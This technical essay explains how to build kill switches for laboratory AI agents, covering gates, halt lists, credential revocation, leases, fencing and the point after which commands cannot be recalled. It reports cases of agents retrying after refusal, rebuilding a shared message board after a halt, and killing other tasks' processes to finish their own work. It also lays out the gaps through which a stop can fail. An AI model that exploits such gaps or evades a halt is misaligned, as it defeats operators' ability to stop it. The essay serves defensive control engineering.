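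An action limited to "at most once" may not happen at all. If the wrapper crashes after the gate has released a dispense but before the pump receives it, the gate will refuse the retry as a duplicate, and nobody can tell from the log alone whether liquid went in. Joshi recommends recording the outcome of such an action as unknown and checking before repeating it. For the pump, checking means reading a scale or looking at the syringe.

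Some actions have several stages, each of which must pass through the gate separately. The gate can block a later stage but cannot undo an earlier one. In Khan's example, a shop first authorizes a payment and later collects it, and rejecting the collection leaves the authorization in place. In a laboratory, an agent might open a valve and then start a pump, and refusing the second command would leave the valve open.

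### Reading the halt list on every request

How soon a stop takes effect depends on how often the gate checks for one. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* describes credentials that last for minutes. Suppose one lasts five minutes and the agent sends a command every two seconds. A system that checked for a stop only when issuing credentials could pass another 150 commands after the technician pressed the switch. One that checked every ten seconds could still pass five.

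Joshi's rule is to check for a stop before every tool run and every new request to the model. Joshi defines a step of the agent's loop as one request to the model plus all the tool runs that follow, so if the check happens only once per step, a tool late in the step can start after the stop.

The objection to checking so often is that it delays every action. *Five Primitives* treats this delay as a firm limit on how slow the check may be, and warns that operators hesitate to use a slow kill switch. But the check can be fast, and SoundGate takes only about 36 nanoseconds to refuse an action from a stopped run. Fetching the halt list from a distant server would take far longer, so a laboratory with one gate should keep the list in the gate's own memory, with a copy on disk, and have the switch write to the list directly.

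A short gap remains between the gate's answer and the wrapper sending the command. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap by having the gate send commands directly to the device. Just before sending each command, the gate checks again while holding a lock that a stop order also needs. Only one operation can hold the lock at a time, so every command comes either before the stop or after it. In 161 runs with real lamps, each of the 1,870 changes in the lamps' state matched a command in the gate's log, and none of the 704 commands that the gate held back changed a lamp.

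An approval request can also stay on someone's screen after the stop, and a late click on "Allow" may then run the action. Removing the held actions, as `stop` does above, prevents this. Joshi adds that the request should disappear from the screen and that the agent should not be told that a person refused, since nobody did.

The response an agent gets when the gate refuses a command matters because the agent may try again. *Five Primitives* observes that agents tend to retry hardest when refused, which can fill a log that has one line per attempt. It instead keeps a single record for each type of unknown action and updates it at each attempt. A gate can similarly keep a count of refusals after a stop. *Agentao* returns each refusal as a message telling the model not to attempt the action by other means. Such messages may reduce retries, but Joshi lists whether models obey them as an open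 question, so the gate has to be ready to refuse the same command repeatedly.

### Sub-agents, retries and scheduled jobs

An agent can hand part of its task to a sub-agent, which runs its own loop and may still be working when the first agent stops. The gate therefore needs a record of which agent started which. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, limits a sub-agent to the permissions shared by everyone in the chain above it. If the gate recalculates those shared permissions for each request, halting one agent leaves everything below it with no permissions. The chain must come from a record that agents can't edit. Zhan and colleagues get one by making agents start sub-agents through a local service, which logs each start and holds the device credentials without sharing them.

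Stopping an agent and its sub-agents may not stop other agents that have read its output. Zhan and colleagues fed faulty data into groups of agents and then used the cancel function of A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, on the faulty agent alone. Harmful actions still followed in 30 of 42 runs, because other agents had already read the bad data and acted on it. Emptying the queues would not have helped much. In a related test, agents had issued only 1 of 76 preventable harmful actions when the alarm came, and the other 75 came later, from work that had not yet started.

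Cancelling every agent prevented the harm in all 42 runs but lost all the unfinished work that the fault could have affected. The team's own system, which traces who has read what, also prevented the harm in all 42 runs and kept a median of 83% or 100% of that work, depending on the setting. The system relies on someone correctly identifying the faulty output, and it fell behind when the team spread 63 agents over 63 simulated sites. A laboratory with three or four agents can simply halt them all.

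The halt may also have to cover agents that don't exist yet. During the OpenAI incident in July, agents used a shared software repository as a message board. Zhan and colleagues recount that OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository, but newly started agents had built another board within two days. The halt list's entry for "all agents" covers such new agents, which a list naming only particular runs would have let through.

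Retries are safe if each one passes through the gate again with its original key. But a message service or pump driver beyond the gate may resend a failed command by itself, so that only the first attempt passes through the gate. The builder should turn off automatic retries beyond the gate and let the wrapper handle them. The wrapper must then treat a stop as final, unlike the programs Joshi describes, which treat a stop received while waiting to retry as one more failure to recover from.

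The gate must also check scheduled jobs when they run. If an agent schedules a dispense on Friday for Sunday and someone stops the agent on Saturday, the gate must still recognize the command as the agent's. Each job should therefore carry the identity of the run that created it, not the scheduler's. Zhan and colleagues' system can also hold a single scheduled action or queued message, which is useful when other jobs in the same queue should go ahead.

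*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that stopping an agent can trigger further activity, and recommends checking afterwards for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access. One trigger is crash recovery. Many agent programs leave a marker when they start a task so they can resume it after a crash, and Joshi notes that a marker left behind by a deliberate stop can make the program resume the work that someone halted. The gate would refuse the resumed commands while the stop lasted. Someone should clear the marker before opening the gate, or the agent may immediately return to the 20 mL dispense.

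## Revoking credentials and releasing leases

A gate can refuse only the commands that pass through it, and an agent usually holds keys to services elsewhere. The laboratory's agent might save results in cloud storage, order chemicals by email or reach the pump through the manufacturer's website. Anyone who has copied one of those keys can use it from another computer. Revoking the keys closes these routes, but the delay depends on how each service checks keys.

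### Two ways to check a token

Many online services use OAuth, a family of standards in which an issuer gives a program an access token. The token is a string that represents permission to use a service, and the program sends it with each request. The program often also holds a refresh token, which it can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), the standard for withdrawing tokens, distinguishes handles from self-contained access tokens. A handle points to a record that the issuer keeps, so the service must check with the issuer every time, and revocation takes effect at the next request. A self-contained token carries its own permissions, so a service can check it without contacting the issuer. If the service never reads the issuer's record of the revocation, the token keeps working until it expires.

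A service can also check a self-contained token with its issuer. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardized this exchange, in which the service sends the token to the issuer and the issuer replies that it is active or inactive. The service may reuse a stored reply to save time, but a token revoked in the meantime then works until that reply expires. Storing replies for 60 seconds can therefore delay revocation as long as using tokens that last 60 seconds. Richer notes that highly sensitive systems can turn this storage off, and a service that moves machinery should do so.

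Two details of the revocation standard can mislead someone building a kill switch. First, it requires issuers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens, so a revocation may stop renewals but leave the current access token working. Second, the issuer accepts a revocation request only from the program that received the token, because the standard was written for programs that log themselves out. A switch outside the agent therefore needs administrative access to the issuer. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft standard, proposes a request that a security tool could send to revoke all of a user's tokens at once.

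Third, the issuer reports success even if the token it receives is invalid, so a switch that sends an outdated token gets the same reply as if it had sent the right one. The only convincing test is to try the token the switch meant to revoke on the service itself.

### What eleven minutes amount to

Okta, which sells identity software, describes the kill switch in its product for AI agents as a manual procedure. An administrator disables the agent's record, the linked application and the associated authorization server. The agent then can't obtain new tokens, but the tokens it already holds remain valid until they expire or the administrator revokes them.

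Suppose a service accepts self-contained tokens that last 15 minutes, and the agent calls it twice a second. If the technician presses the switch 4 minutes after the agent received its token, the token has 11 minutes left, enough for 1,320 more calls. Disabling all three components in Okta would not change that number. Explicit revocation would help only if the service received notice of it.

A shorter lifetime reduces the number of calls but requires more renewals. The table assumes two calls a second, an agent that runs continuously and a service that never contacts the issuer.

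| Token lifetime | Most calls after the switch | Average, if pressed at a random moment | Renewals per agent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 86,400 | 43,200 | 2 |
| 1 hour | 7,200 | 3,600 | 24 |
| 15 minutes | 1,800 | 900 | 96 |
| 60 seconds | 120 | 60 | 1,440 |

With 60-second tokens, every agent also stops working within a minute if the issuer fails. To keep working through a brief fault, an agent could renew its token every 30 seconds, but this doubles the number of renewals and still leaves the issuer only 30 seconds to recover. Clock errors also matter more, since 20 seconds is a third of the token's life.

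According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*, the company tried shorter token lifetimes, but they made its services less reliable without eliminating the risk. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) compares tokens that expire after 5 minutes with tokens that are checked with the issuer on every use. The check adds delay, which the paper describes as acceptable in most cases because it allows a token to be revoked at short notice.

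For equipment, even 60 seconds is too long. A single call can start a 20 mL dispense, so reducing the number of calls from 1,320 to 60 does little to protect someone standing beside the vessel. Short-lived tokens therefore suit outside services that can't check with the issuer, but the gate must still check every command sent to a device.

### How large providers cut off a session

A service could avoid both long delays and constant checks with the issuer if the issuer notified it of each revocation. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) reports that an earlier proposal, a published list of revoked tokens, expired without becoming a standard. The approach that succeeded sends messages directly between issuers and services. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved final specifications for these shared signals in September 2025. One of them, *OpenID CAEP 1.0*, defines a "session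 revoked" message and covers robotic users as well as human ones.

Microsoft uses this approach in Entra, its identity service. When an administrator disables an account, Entra notifies services such as Exchange and SharePoint, which then reject the account's tokens even if they have not expired. Microsoft aims for a nearly immediate response but warns it can take up to 15 minutes. Tokens in these sessions can last up to 28 hours, compared with one hour by default, so a service that misses the notification could keep accepting a token for more than a day.

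Agents often run under software identities, which have narrower support for immediate revocation. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, it works only for requests to Microsoft Graph, the company's interface to its cloud data. It does not cover managed identities, which Microsoft's Azure cloud platform creates and maintains for programs. A laboratory should therefore check which type of identity its agent uses before relying on immediate revocation.

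Amazon's cloud service, AWS, instead lets an administrator remove all of a temporary credential's permissions while the credential remains valid. AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* explains that nobody can revoke these credentials once AWS has issued them, but that AWS evaluates their permissions at every use. Removing permissions is useful because the credentials can last a long time. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* gives a default lifetime of 12 hours, a maximum of 36 hours and a minimum of 15 minutes, so these credentials cannot have the 60-second lifetime in the table.

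The quickest method is a button described in AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*. It applies to a role, a set of permissions that people and programs can take on temporarily. The button adds a rule that denies all access to sessions that began before a cutoff time. AWS sets the cutoff about 30 seconds ahead to catch sessions that start while the rule is still spreading through its systems.

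If the agent takes on the role again after those 30 seconds, it gets a new session that the rule does not cover, so the administrator must also remove the agent's right to take on the role. Some storage and other resources have their own access rules, and AWS advises adding an explicit denial there too. It also warns that policy changes may not take effect for a few minutes.

The button affects everyone using the role, including any program the laboratory relies on to stop the pump. AWS can block just one agent if its sessions carry a source identity, a label that no one can change once it is set. The label stays attached when the agent uses one role to take on another, whereas an ordinary session name can change.

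### Keys the agent has passed on

Revoking an agent's own token may not affect credentials derived from it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which every local sign suggests that an agent has stopped. The agent has queued a message and reserved something with an outside provider. The controller then receives confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes the agent's token and sees its process exit. But the queue has already accepted the message, so a remote worker can still turn the reservation into an action.

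Each sign is accurate but covers only part of the problem. The confirmation shows that someone received the request to cancel, the exit that one process ended, and the revocation that the issuer no longer accepts one token. The worker has its own credential and does not depend on that process or token.

One remedy is to make a sub-agent's credential depend on its parent's. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an existing scheme in which credentials remain usable only while the parent regularly proves that it is still running. If the parent stops, all the agents below it lose access after a limited time. The issuer should refuse the parent's proofs as soon as the kill switch is triggered, because an agent blocked at the gate may still be running and sending them.

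Revocation is harder when a sub-agent has several parents. In an example from *VERA* (2026), a specialist agent works for both a scheduling agent and a billing agent. If one parent is stopped, cutting off the specialist completely would interrupt legitimate work for the other, but leaving it alone could let it finish the stopped agent's task under the other parent's authority. Zhu and Wang let a shared agent continue only after it has explicitly switched to permissions that don't depend on the stopped parent. In a laboratory emergency, it is simpler to halt the shared agent and sort out its permissions afterwards.

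Zhu and Wang also specify that the controller should report either that the old authority has ended, that something is still active, or that the result is indeterminate. A timeout or missing reply always counts as indeterminate. A service that cannot be queried and provides no expiry or final receipt can therefore never support a finding that the old authority has ended. If the pump manufacturer's website is such a service, the laboratory should not let an agent use it.

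### Permissions that come back after a restore

The shortest-lived credential is one that works only once. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a system that gives an agent a single-use token for each approved action, so after a stop the only tokens left are for approved actions it has not yet taken. But a token is single-use only if the system records that the agent has used it.

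Many agent programs save checkpoints, copies of the agent's state that a person can restore after an error. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how restoring a checkpoint can also restore a permission the agent has already used. In its scenario, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent receives a single-use token and deletes the data. An employee then rewinds the agent to just after the approval. The agent has the token again, with no memory of having used it, and the employee directs it to delete a different customer's data.

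Both attempts to reuse a token succeeded when the server checked only the token's signature. The server rejected every attempt when it kept its own list of used tokens. Two attempts alone would be weak evidence for a success rate, but these were expected to succeed because a token's signature doesn't change between uses.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether a restored agent repeats its actions. The agent paid someone through a simulated bank, crashed, and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the payment. It paid twice in all ten trials, while ten trials without a restore produced no duplicate payments. The bank was designed to catch repeats by their reference number, but the model made up a new number each time. This is another reason to build the gate's action keys from the recipe instead of letting the model invent them.

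Their proposed defence would log every irreversible action and use a second language model to judge whether a new request repeats an old one. They had not built it, and they acknowledged that this model could misjudge a request or be deceived. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) added a precise specification, tests of five frameworks and a repair to the software that saves checkpoints.

Restoring a server from a backup can also return its records to an earlier state. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report about HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores secrets, in which a single-use token reappeared after someone restored the database from a snapshot, and nobody could revoke it. A laboratory that restores its gate from last night's backup could similarly lose a stop issued this morning. It should keep the list of stops and revocations outside the backup, or cancel all older credentials after any restore.

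Rewinding the agent also has limited use. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used Claude to analyse 95 failed runs and found that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35. In most of the others, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

### How a lease works

Credentials determine what an agent may do, while leases determine who may use a device at a given time. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced the idea as a way for many computers to keep local copies of files on a shared server. Each computer receives a lease on a file for, say, 10 seconds. During that time it can read its copy without asking the server, and the server won't let anyone change the file without the computer's consent. When the lease runs out, the computer must renew it before using the copy again. If the computer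 crashes or the network fails, the server waits for the lease to expire.

The two sides must agree closely enough on when that happens. The holder learns of the lease a little after the server grants it, and their clocks may differ, so Gray and Cheriton have the holder stop early:

```
usable time = granted time − delivery time − allowance for clock error
```

If a lease lasts 10 seconds, the message takes 0.1 seconds and the clocks may differ by 0.4 seconds, the holder should treat the lease as expired after 9.5 seconds.

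If the server's clock runs fast or the holder's clock runs slow, the server may give the device to someone else while the first holder still treats its lease as valid. A slow server clock or a fast holder clock causes only unnecessary renewals. If the server sends the lease as a duration instead of an expiry time, the two clocks need only run at nearly the same speed.

If the lease server crashes and restarts without a record of its leases, it could give the pump to a second agent while the first is still using it. In Gray and Cheriton's solution, the server saves the length of the longest lease it has granted and, after a restart, waits that long before allowing anything that could conflict with an earlier lease.

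In their model of a single computer's file use, even a 10-second lease cut the messages needed to keep copies consistent to a tenth of the number needed when checking every time. When the lease runs out, the computer stops reading its copy because its own software checks the lease. A pump motor that is already turning makes no such check, so the end of a lease does not stop it.

Suppose the agent must keep renewing a 10-second lease on the pump during a 120-second dispense. The technician blocks the agent 30 seconds in, just after a renewal, and the renewals stop. Ten seconds later, the lease expires and the pump appears free to other users. By then it has delivered about 6.7 mL, and it will deliver another 13.3 mL over the remaining 80 seconds.

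### Refusing late commands by number

An expired lease also doesn't stop a late command. An agent program might confirm that it holds the lease on a pump, freeze for 20 seconds while its computer is busy, and then send "dispense 20 mL" without checking again. By then the lease may have expired and a technician may have taken over the pump.

Fencing solves this by having the receiver refuse any command issued under a right older than the newest one it knows of. The lease server numbers its leases in order. If the agent held lease 33 and the technician now holds lease 34, the receiver refuses anything sent under 33. Few pumps can compare such numbers, so the gate usually has to do it:

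```
new_lease(number):              only the lease server may call this
    save number to disk as newest

receive(command, number):
    if number is not newest:    refuse
    send command to the pump
```

The lease server should send the gate the number of lease 34 as soon as it grants the lease. If the gate received the new number only with the technician's first command, it could accept a late command from the agent before then. Saving the number to disk keeps a restart from making old leases valid again. The lease number on each command must come from a signed lease or from the gate's own records, because an agent that writes its own number could write 34.

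Zhu and Wang apply the same principle to all of an agent's authority at once. Every permission carries a period number, called an epoch. A stop raises that number at the issuer, which prevents new permissions under the old one. Each service must then install its own fence against the old number. In simulated tests, an already scheduled action still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only raised the number at the issuer. The action was rejected in two runs that also installed a fence, in one after a restart, and in one with an outdated process. These are a few scripted runs without real providers, but they show why raising the number at the issuer isn't enough by itself.

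Refusing lease 33 prevents a second dispense but leaves the first one running.

### LeaseGuard and the agent that loses its place

*LeaseGuard* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, in which an agent completes its own task by interrupting another agent that is still working. For instance, an agent that needs a network port may kill the program already using it. Even if the agent has permission to kill programs, that doesn't determine whether it should kill this one.

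LeaseGuard is a gate that keeps a renewable lease for each resource. The lease records the task using the resource, the account behind that task, an expiry time and a test of whether the task is still healthy. When another agent requests an action, LeaseGuard identifies the resource the action would affect, even if the agent uses a different name for it, and then checks the lease and the health of the current task. Harmless actions go ahead, but a destructive one needs a single-use permission for that resource. Otherwise, LeaseGuard may limit the action, suggest an alternative or tell the agent to wait.

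In the evaluation, two small language models chose the actions in 60 conflicts over files, locks, ports and computing capacity. The table shows the range across the two.

| Protection | Healthy task destroyed | New task completed without destroying the old one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83–92% | 7–15% |
| Prompt asking the model to preserve existing work | 68–78% | 22% |
| Ban on destructive operations | 0% | 7–15% |
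| Lock that admits one request at a time | 83–92% | 7–15% |
| LeaseGuard | 0% | 90–93% |

The lock did not help because it controlled only the order of requests, not whether one task could displace another. The ban protected every existing task but blocked most new ones. LeaseGuard's own decisions took less than 0.1 milliseconds on average, but asking the model to choose an alternative added one to three seconds.

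Two weaknesses in LeaseGuard matter for laboratory equipment. An early version accepted a task's name as proof of ownership, so an agent that gave another task's name could destroy that task's work. The later version also checks the account, which the agent can't choose. The second weakness, which remains, is that if a healthy task misses a renewal, its lease expires and LeaseGuard lets another agent displace it. Zhu and colleagues conclude that expiry alone doesn't show that the holder has stopped, and they recommend checking the holder's health before giving the resource to another agent.

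A kill switch creates this situation because it stops lease renewals while the pump may still be moving. The study involved no physical devices, and its models were far less capable than current ones. But the flaw is in the rule for expired leases, so a better model would not fix it.

### The order of the steps

The switch can now carry out its duties in an order that keeps the pump under someone's control throughout:

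1. Close the gate to the agent and its sub-agents, and stop renewing their tokens. Put their leases on hold, so that they can't expire into someone else's hands.
2. Stop the device, using a credential that belongs to the switch and not to the agent.
3. Confirm that the device is at rest.
4. Revoke the agent's remaining credentials, including any it has passed on.
5. Raise the lease number at the gate and release the device.

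The gate comes first because an agent that can still send commands might restart the pump after the stop. The switch can immediately revoke keys to email, cloud storage and other services that play no part in stopping the device, rather than waiting for step 4, as long as this doesn't delay the stop command.

Revoking everything first can disable the stop, even though it seems safer. Suppose the laboratory controls the pump through AWS, and its stop program uses the same role as the agent. The AWS button denies access to both. For about 30 seconds, it also denies any new session the stop program opens, and the pump delivers another 5 mL in that time. Even after that, the program may keep trying the old credentials, because AWS's command-line tool stores them until they expire or someone deletes them.

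The stop credential should therefore be separate, and it should permit only stopping the device and reading its state. Unlike the agent's tokens, it should last a long time, and the gate should be able to check it locally, so that a failed issuer or lost internet connection can't prevent a stop. That makes it easier to steal, but a thief could only interrupt an experiment. Cooling the vessel or drawing liquid back out afterwards requires another credential.

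Step 2 should leave the device in its safe state, which for the syringe pump means a halted plunger. The pump's reply to the stop command shows only that it received the command, so the switch needs to confirm the halt with a reading the agent can't alter, such as the weight on the scale under the vessel. At full speed, the pump adds about 0.8 mL in five seconds, which a laboratory scale would easily detect. At a hundredth of that speed, the same change would take several minutes to appear.

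If the scale reading is still rising or is missing, the switch should keep the lease on hold and call a person to use the pump's emergency stop. Treating a missing reading as a sign that the pump has stopped would be dangerous. A record of revoked credentials cannot replace the scale reading, because Zhu and Wang's proof that an agent's authority has ended explicitly does not cover whether anything in the physical world has stopped.

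Releasing the lease before the pump stops puts the next user at risk. If the switch releases it at 30 seconds while the pump is still running, a colleague may claim the pump at 40 seconds, reset the scale to zero and prepare a new experiment. Another 13.3 mL then enters the vessel and appears in the colleague's records as liquid from the new run. Worse, the colleague may see "available" on the screen and reach in to change the syringe while the motor is still pushing it.

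## Finding the point after which a command cannot be recalled

A command can be withdrawn, so that none of its effect happens, only before its commit point. This point may come milliseconds or minutes after the agent sends the command, depending on where the command has to wait. Once a pump has started dispensing, for example, a stop command halts the plunger but cannot undo what the pump has already dispensed. Anyone who builds a kill switch has to find the commit point for every kind of command the agent can send, because pressing the switch after that point can at best cut the effect short.

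### Why a recall fails

A sender often loses control of a command once it has handed the command over. *Stop Means Stop* gives the example of an email, which a program cannot take back by itself after handing it over for delivery. Similarly, once a laboratory queue has passed a job to the pump, deleting the job from the queue has no effect. Zhan and colleagues compared the stops built into several agent frameworks and found that all the pre-action checks run inside the agent's own software, and none run at the actuator.

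Some devices and services have no way to cancel a command. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, makes cancellation optional. The protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) allows a server to ignore a cancellation if the server cannot cancel the request, has already finished it or does not recognize it. The protocol has no message that confirms a cancellation, so the sender cannot tell from silence whether the server has stopped or is still working.

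The protocol also advises the program that cancelled a request to ignore any response that arrives afterwards. That makes sense for a web search, but a pump's late response may be the only report that all 20 mL went in, so the kill switch should log it even if the agent program discards it.

ROS 2, a widely used collection of robot software, returns more informative replies to cancellation requests. Biggs, Perron and Loretz (2019) describe its "actions", in which a program sends a goal, such as a position for an arm, and receives progress reports and a final result. *rclrs 0.7.0*, the docs.rs documentation for a ROS 2 programming library, lists four possible replies to a cancellation: the server will try to cancel the goal, it will not try, it does not recognise the goal, or the goal has already ended. Even the first reply means only that the server will try, so the switch still has to check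 that the arm has stopped.

A cancellation can also arrive too late. This is more likely if the operator has to cancel commands one at a time, as in the A2A protocol. Zhan and colleagues note that A2A has no "cancel all" and that, under the protocol, "success is not guaranteed" for any cancellation. ROS's *Function rcl_action_process_cancel_request* describes a single request that covers every goal accepted up to a given time, which is better for a kill switch. But the function only selects the goals, and the program running each one still has to end it.

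Waiting commands need their own test. In *Canceling queued action goals*, märve (2022) reported that a ROS 2 program never handled the cancellation of a waiting goal while another goal was running. One forum post is weak evidence, and the fault may have been in the user's own code. But a switch with this fault would stop the arm's current movement and leave the next one in the queue, and testing for it takes only two commands.

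Sometimes nobody can tell whether the cancellation arrived in time. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* that a response can time out after the change has taken effect. The sender then sees the same error whether the pump never received the dispense command or completed it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), like Joshi, recommends checking the outcome before trying again. A technician needs to make the same check after a stop, because the right treatment for the vessel depends on what went into it.

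Finally, the command may have already had a physical effect that a message cannot undo. A message cannot take liquid back out of a vessel, and soil already in the air keeps falling after someone stops the excavator.

### Real actions and the rule of delay

Database designers met this problem decades ago. They group changes into transactions, which take effect completely or not at all, so that a bank transfer never stops halfway. If a transaction fails, the database undoes its changes from a log of the old values. Jim Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, who is not the Gray of the leases paper, saw that this works only for some actions and sorted them into three classes:

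- **Unprotected** actions, such as writing to a temporary file, need no undoing.
- **Protected** actions, such as changing a database record, are ones the system can and must undo.
- **Real** actions, such as paying out cash or moving an airplane's wing surfaces, are ones nobody can undo.

Gray compares the log to the thread that Theseus unwound in the Labyrinth. The thread led him back to the entrance, but it did not bring the Minotaur back to life. In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, Gray gave two more examples of actions that cannot be undone, drilling a hole in metal and firing a missile.

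Gray's rule is to delay real actions until the transaction commits. Until then, the system only records them in a log, so they never happen if the transaction fails. After the commit, the system carries out the logged actions. Each action has a number, so a restart halfway through does not repeat any of them.

Research on crash recovery led to a similar rule. A computer that crashes can return to a saved earlier state, but a printer or cash machine connected to it cannot. So before the system sends output to such a device, it must make sure it can recover the state from which it sends that output. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues call this the output commit problem in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*. Meeting this requirement delays output and may slow the program.

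The output-commit rule protects against crashes but not against bad decisions, because a system could recover perfectly to the state in which it chose the wrong volume. The delay also helps a kill switch, because pressing the switch while a command is waiting withdraws it completely. Suppose the gate holds each dispense for 40 seconds and displays the volume. The technician who needed 30 seconds to notice the mistake would have caught it before anything entered the vessel. The hold adds a third to a 120-second dispense, which many experiments could tolerate.

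*Cordon* (2026) applies the idea to whole agent tasks by collecting a task's pending effects and making one decision before any irreversible ones occur. It also notes that an early check can block an effect before any damage but has little behaviour to examine, while a later check has more to examine but may be too late to prevent anything.

A laboratory often cannot hold back every real action until the experiment is over, because the agent has to measure the result of one dispense before it can choose the next. Gray was unsure whether transactions would work outside data processing. Delaying individual commands is more practical, though the builder will probably have to add the delay. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, found a mechanism for undoing changes in only 27 of 435 works.

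### What can change after the last check

Conditions can change while a command waits to take effect. D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for factory equipment in *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*. In their example, a planner built on a language model generates a command to restart a conveyor. This takes about a second, and the command may then wait for someone to confirm it. Meanwhile, an operator pauses the line to clear a jam. The command is still correctly formed, but the conveyor would now start while someone is working on it.

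They separate moments that a log often merges into one:

- **Decision:** the planner chooses the action.
- **Last check:** the gate reads the state of the line for the last time.
- **Release:** the gate passes the command to the software that carries it to the machine.
- **Effect:** the controller starts the action.

Any pause between the last check and the effect comes too late for the gate. So do some earlier pauses, because the gate does not read the line itself. The controller holds the true state and sends changes to a central store, and the gate reads the copy there. The stretch of time in which a pause can escape is therefore:

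```
unprotected interval = delay of the copy + time from last check to effect
```

If a pause takes 10 milliseconds to reach the copy that the system checks, and a command takes effect 15 milliseconds after the last check, then a pause issued in the 10 milliseconds before that check or the 15 milliseconds after it will not stop the command. Faster equipment shortens this interval but cannot remove it.

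D'Agati and colleagues also tried a stricter method, in which the store checks the state and records the authorization in one indivisible step. This fixes the exact order of authorizations and pauses, which helps an investigator afterwards. But the command still has to travel to the machine, and about as many pauses as before failed to stop a command.

The fix that worked was to move the last check into the controller. An industrial controller runs its program in a short repeating cycle, here every 10 milliseconds. If it checks the line's state and starts the conveyor in the same cycle, no pause can come between the check and the start.

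The controller can make this check with an interlock, which tests whether the line is running now, or with a version check. For a version check, the controller increases a number whenever the line's state changes, and rejects the command if the number has changed since the gate's check. The table shows results from a test system on one server.

| Last check | Conveyor started on a paused line | Old command executed after a pause and resume |
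|---|---|---|
| At the gate, on a copy | 567 of 1,100 | 277 of 1,000 |
| In the controller, interlock | 0 of 1,100 | 285 of 1,000 |
| In the controller, version check | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 1,000 |

The zeros follow from the design, as D'Agati and colleagues say, and mainly confirm that they built it correctly. The 567 depends on when they chose to inject the pauses, so it is not a rate to expect in a factory. The timing of the escapes is more useful. On the single server, when a pause came 6 to 16 milliseconds after a command was submitted, the command escaped at least half the time. The same was true at 20 to 40 milliseconds on a local wireless network, and at 160 to 200 milliseconds over a long-distance connection, where 200 was the longest delay they tried.

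Whether such an interval matters depends on how often the agent sends commands. If the interval is 25 milliseconds and the agent sends one command a minute, a pause at a random moment has about a 1 in 2,400 chance of coming too late to stop a command. At 20 commands a second, the chance is one half. For the slow syringe pump, the 90 seconds of pumping that remain after someone presses the switch matter far more. If a command could start a robot arm moving towards someone's hand, even a rare failure to stop it may be unacceptable.

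The last column of the table describes a familiar laboratory situation. A technician pauses the pump, replaces the syringe with one holding a different liquid, and presses "resume". Because the pump is ready, an interlock would accept a dispense command sent before the change, and the pump would deliver the wrong liquid. A version check would reject that command.

### Keeping the check from refusing everything

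Version checks can block valid commands, because a change that doesn't matter can also advance the version number. Zheng, Long and colleagues describe a data snapshot whose version advances when someone adds an audit record, even though the snapshot is as fit for use as before. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) therefore measures both how many invalid commands get through and how many valid ones do. A gate that refused every command would score perfectly on the first measure but would also block every valid command.

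If irrelevant updates arrive at random at a rate of λ per second, and the gate compares version numbers that it read Δ seconds apart, D'Agati and colleagues give the chance of refusing a valid command as:

```
chance of a needless refusal = 1 − e^(−λΔ)
```

At 100 updates a second and 5 milliseconds, that is 39%. In one test, the controller tracked three fast-changing values besides the state of the line. With a single version number for everything, 37% of valid commands failed to execute when each value changed 20 times a second, and all failed at 100 times a second. With a version number that covered only the state of the line, the controller refused no valid commands. The pump's version number should change when someone pauses the pump or replaces the syringe, but not when a temperature reading moves by a tenth of a degree.

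The method has other limits. All the controllers were software, and in one test the "effect" was a changed value in memory, so the method has not been tested on real motors. A version check protects only the state that the controller holds. If a pump can safely dispense only while a separate heater stays below 60 °C, the pump's controller has only a copy of that temperature, and the real temperature can still change between the check and the dispense.

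Most laboratory pumps cannot check a version number. A builder could put a small controller on the pump's only cable that has the pause button, stores the version number and makes the final check. This shortens the unprotected interval to the time a command takes to travel the last stretch of cable plus the pump's reaction time. It fails if the technician uses the pause button on the pump's front panel instead, because the controller would detect that pause only afterwards.

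The longer a command waits, the more it needs a fresh check. D'Agati and colleagues examined the log of a factory workshop and found that conditions changed within a minute for fewer than 1% of decisions, unless the decision came just as a machine fell idle. Within an hour, they changed for 5% to 43% of decisions, depending on how the workshop scheduled its jobs. A dispense that waits until after lunch for a person's approval should therefore go through every check again before the gate releases it.

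### A stop that invalidates earlier commands

A gate should refuse to start a machine when in doubt, but it should not refuse to stop one for the same reason. XAIR, the gate that D'Agati and colleagues built, checks only that a stop command is correctly formed. It does not refuse a stop because the command is old or the central store is unreachable. The operator decides in advance which commands count as stops, so an agent cannot get a restart through by calling it a stop. Emergency stops keep their own path outside XAIR.

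A stop must also deal with commands that are already on their way to the same machine. XAIR does this with a form of fencing that uses times instead of lease numbers:

```
stop(machine):
    last_stop[machine] = time now
    send the stop to the machine

last_check(command):
    if last_stop[command.machine] is later than command.decision_time:
        refuse
```

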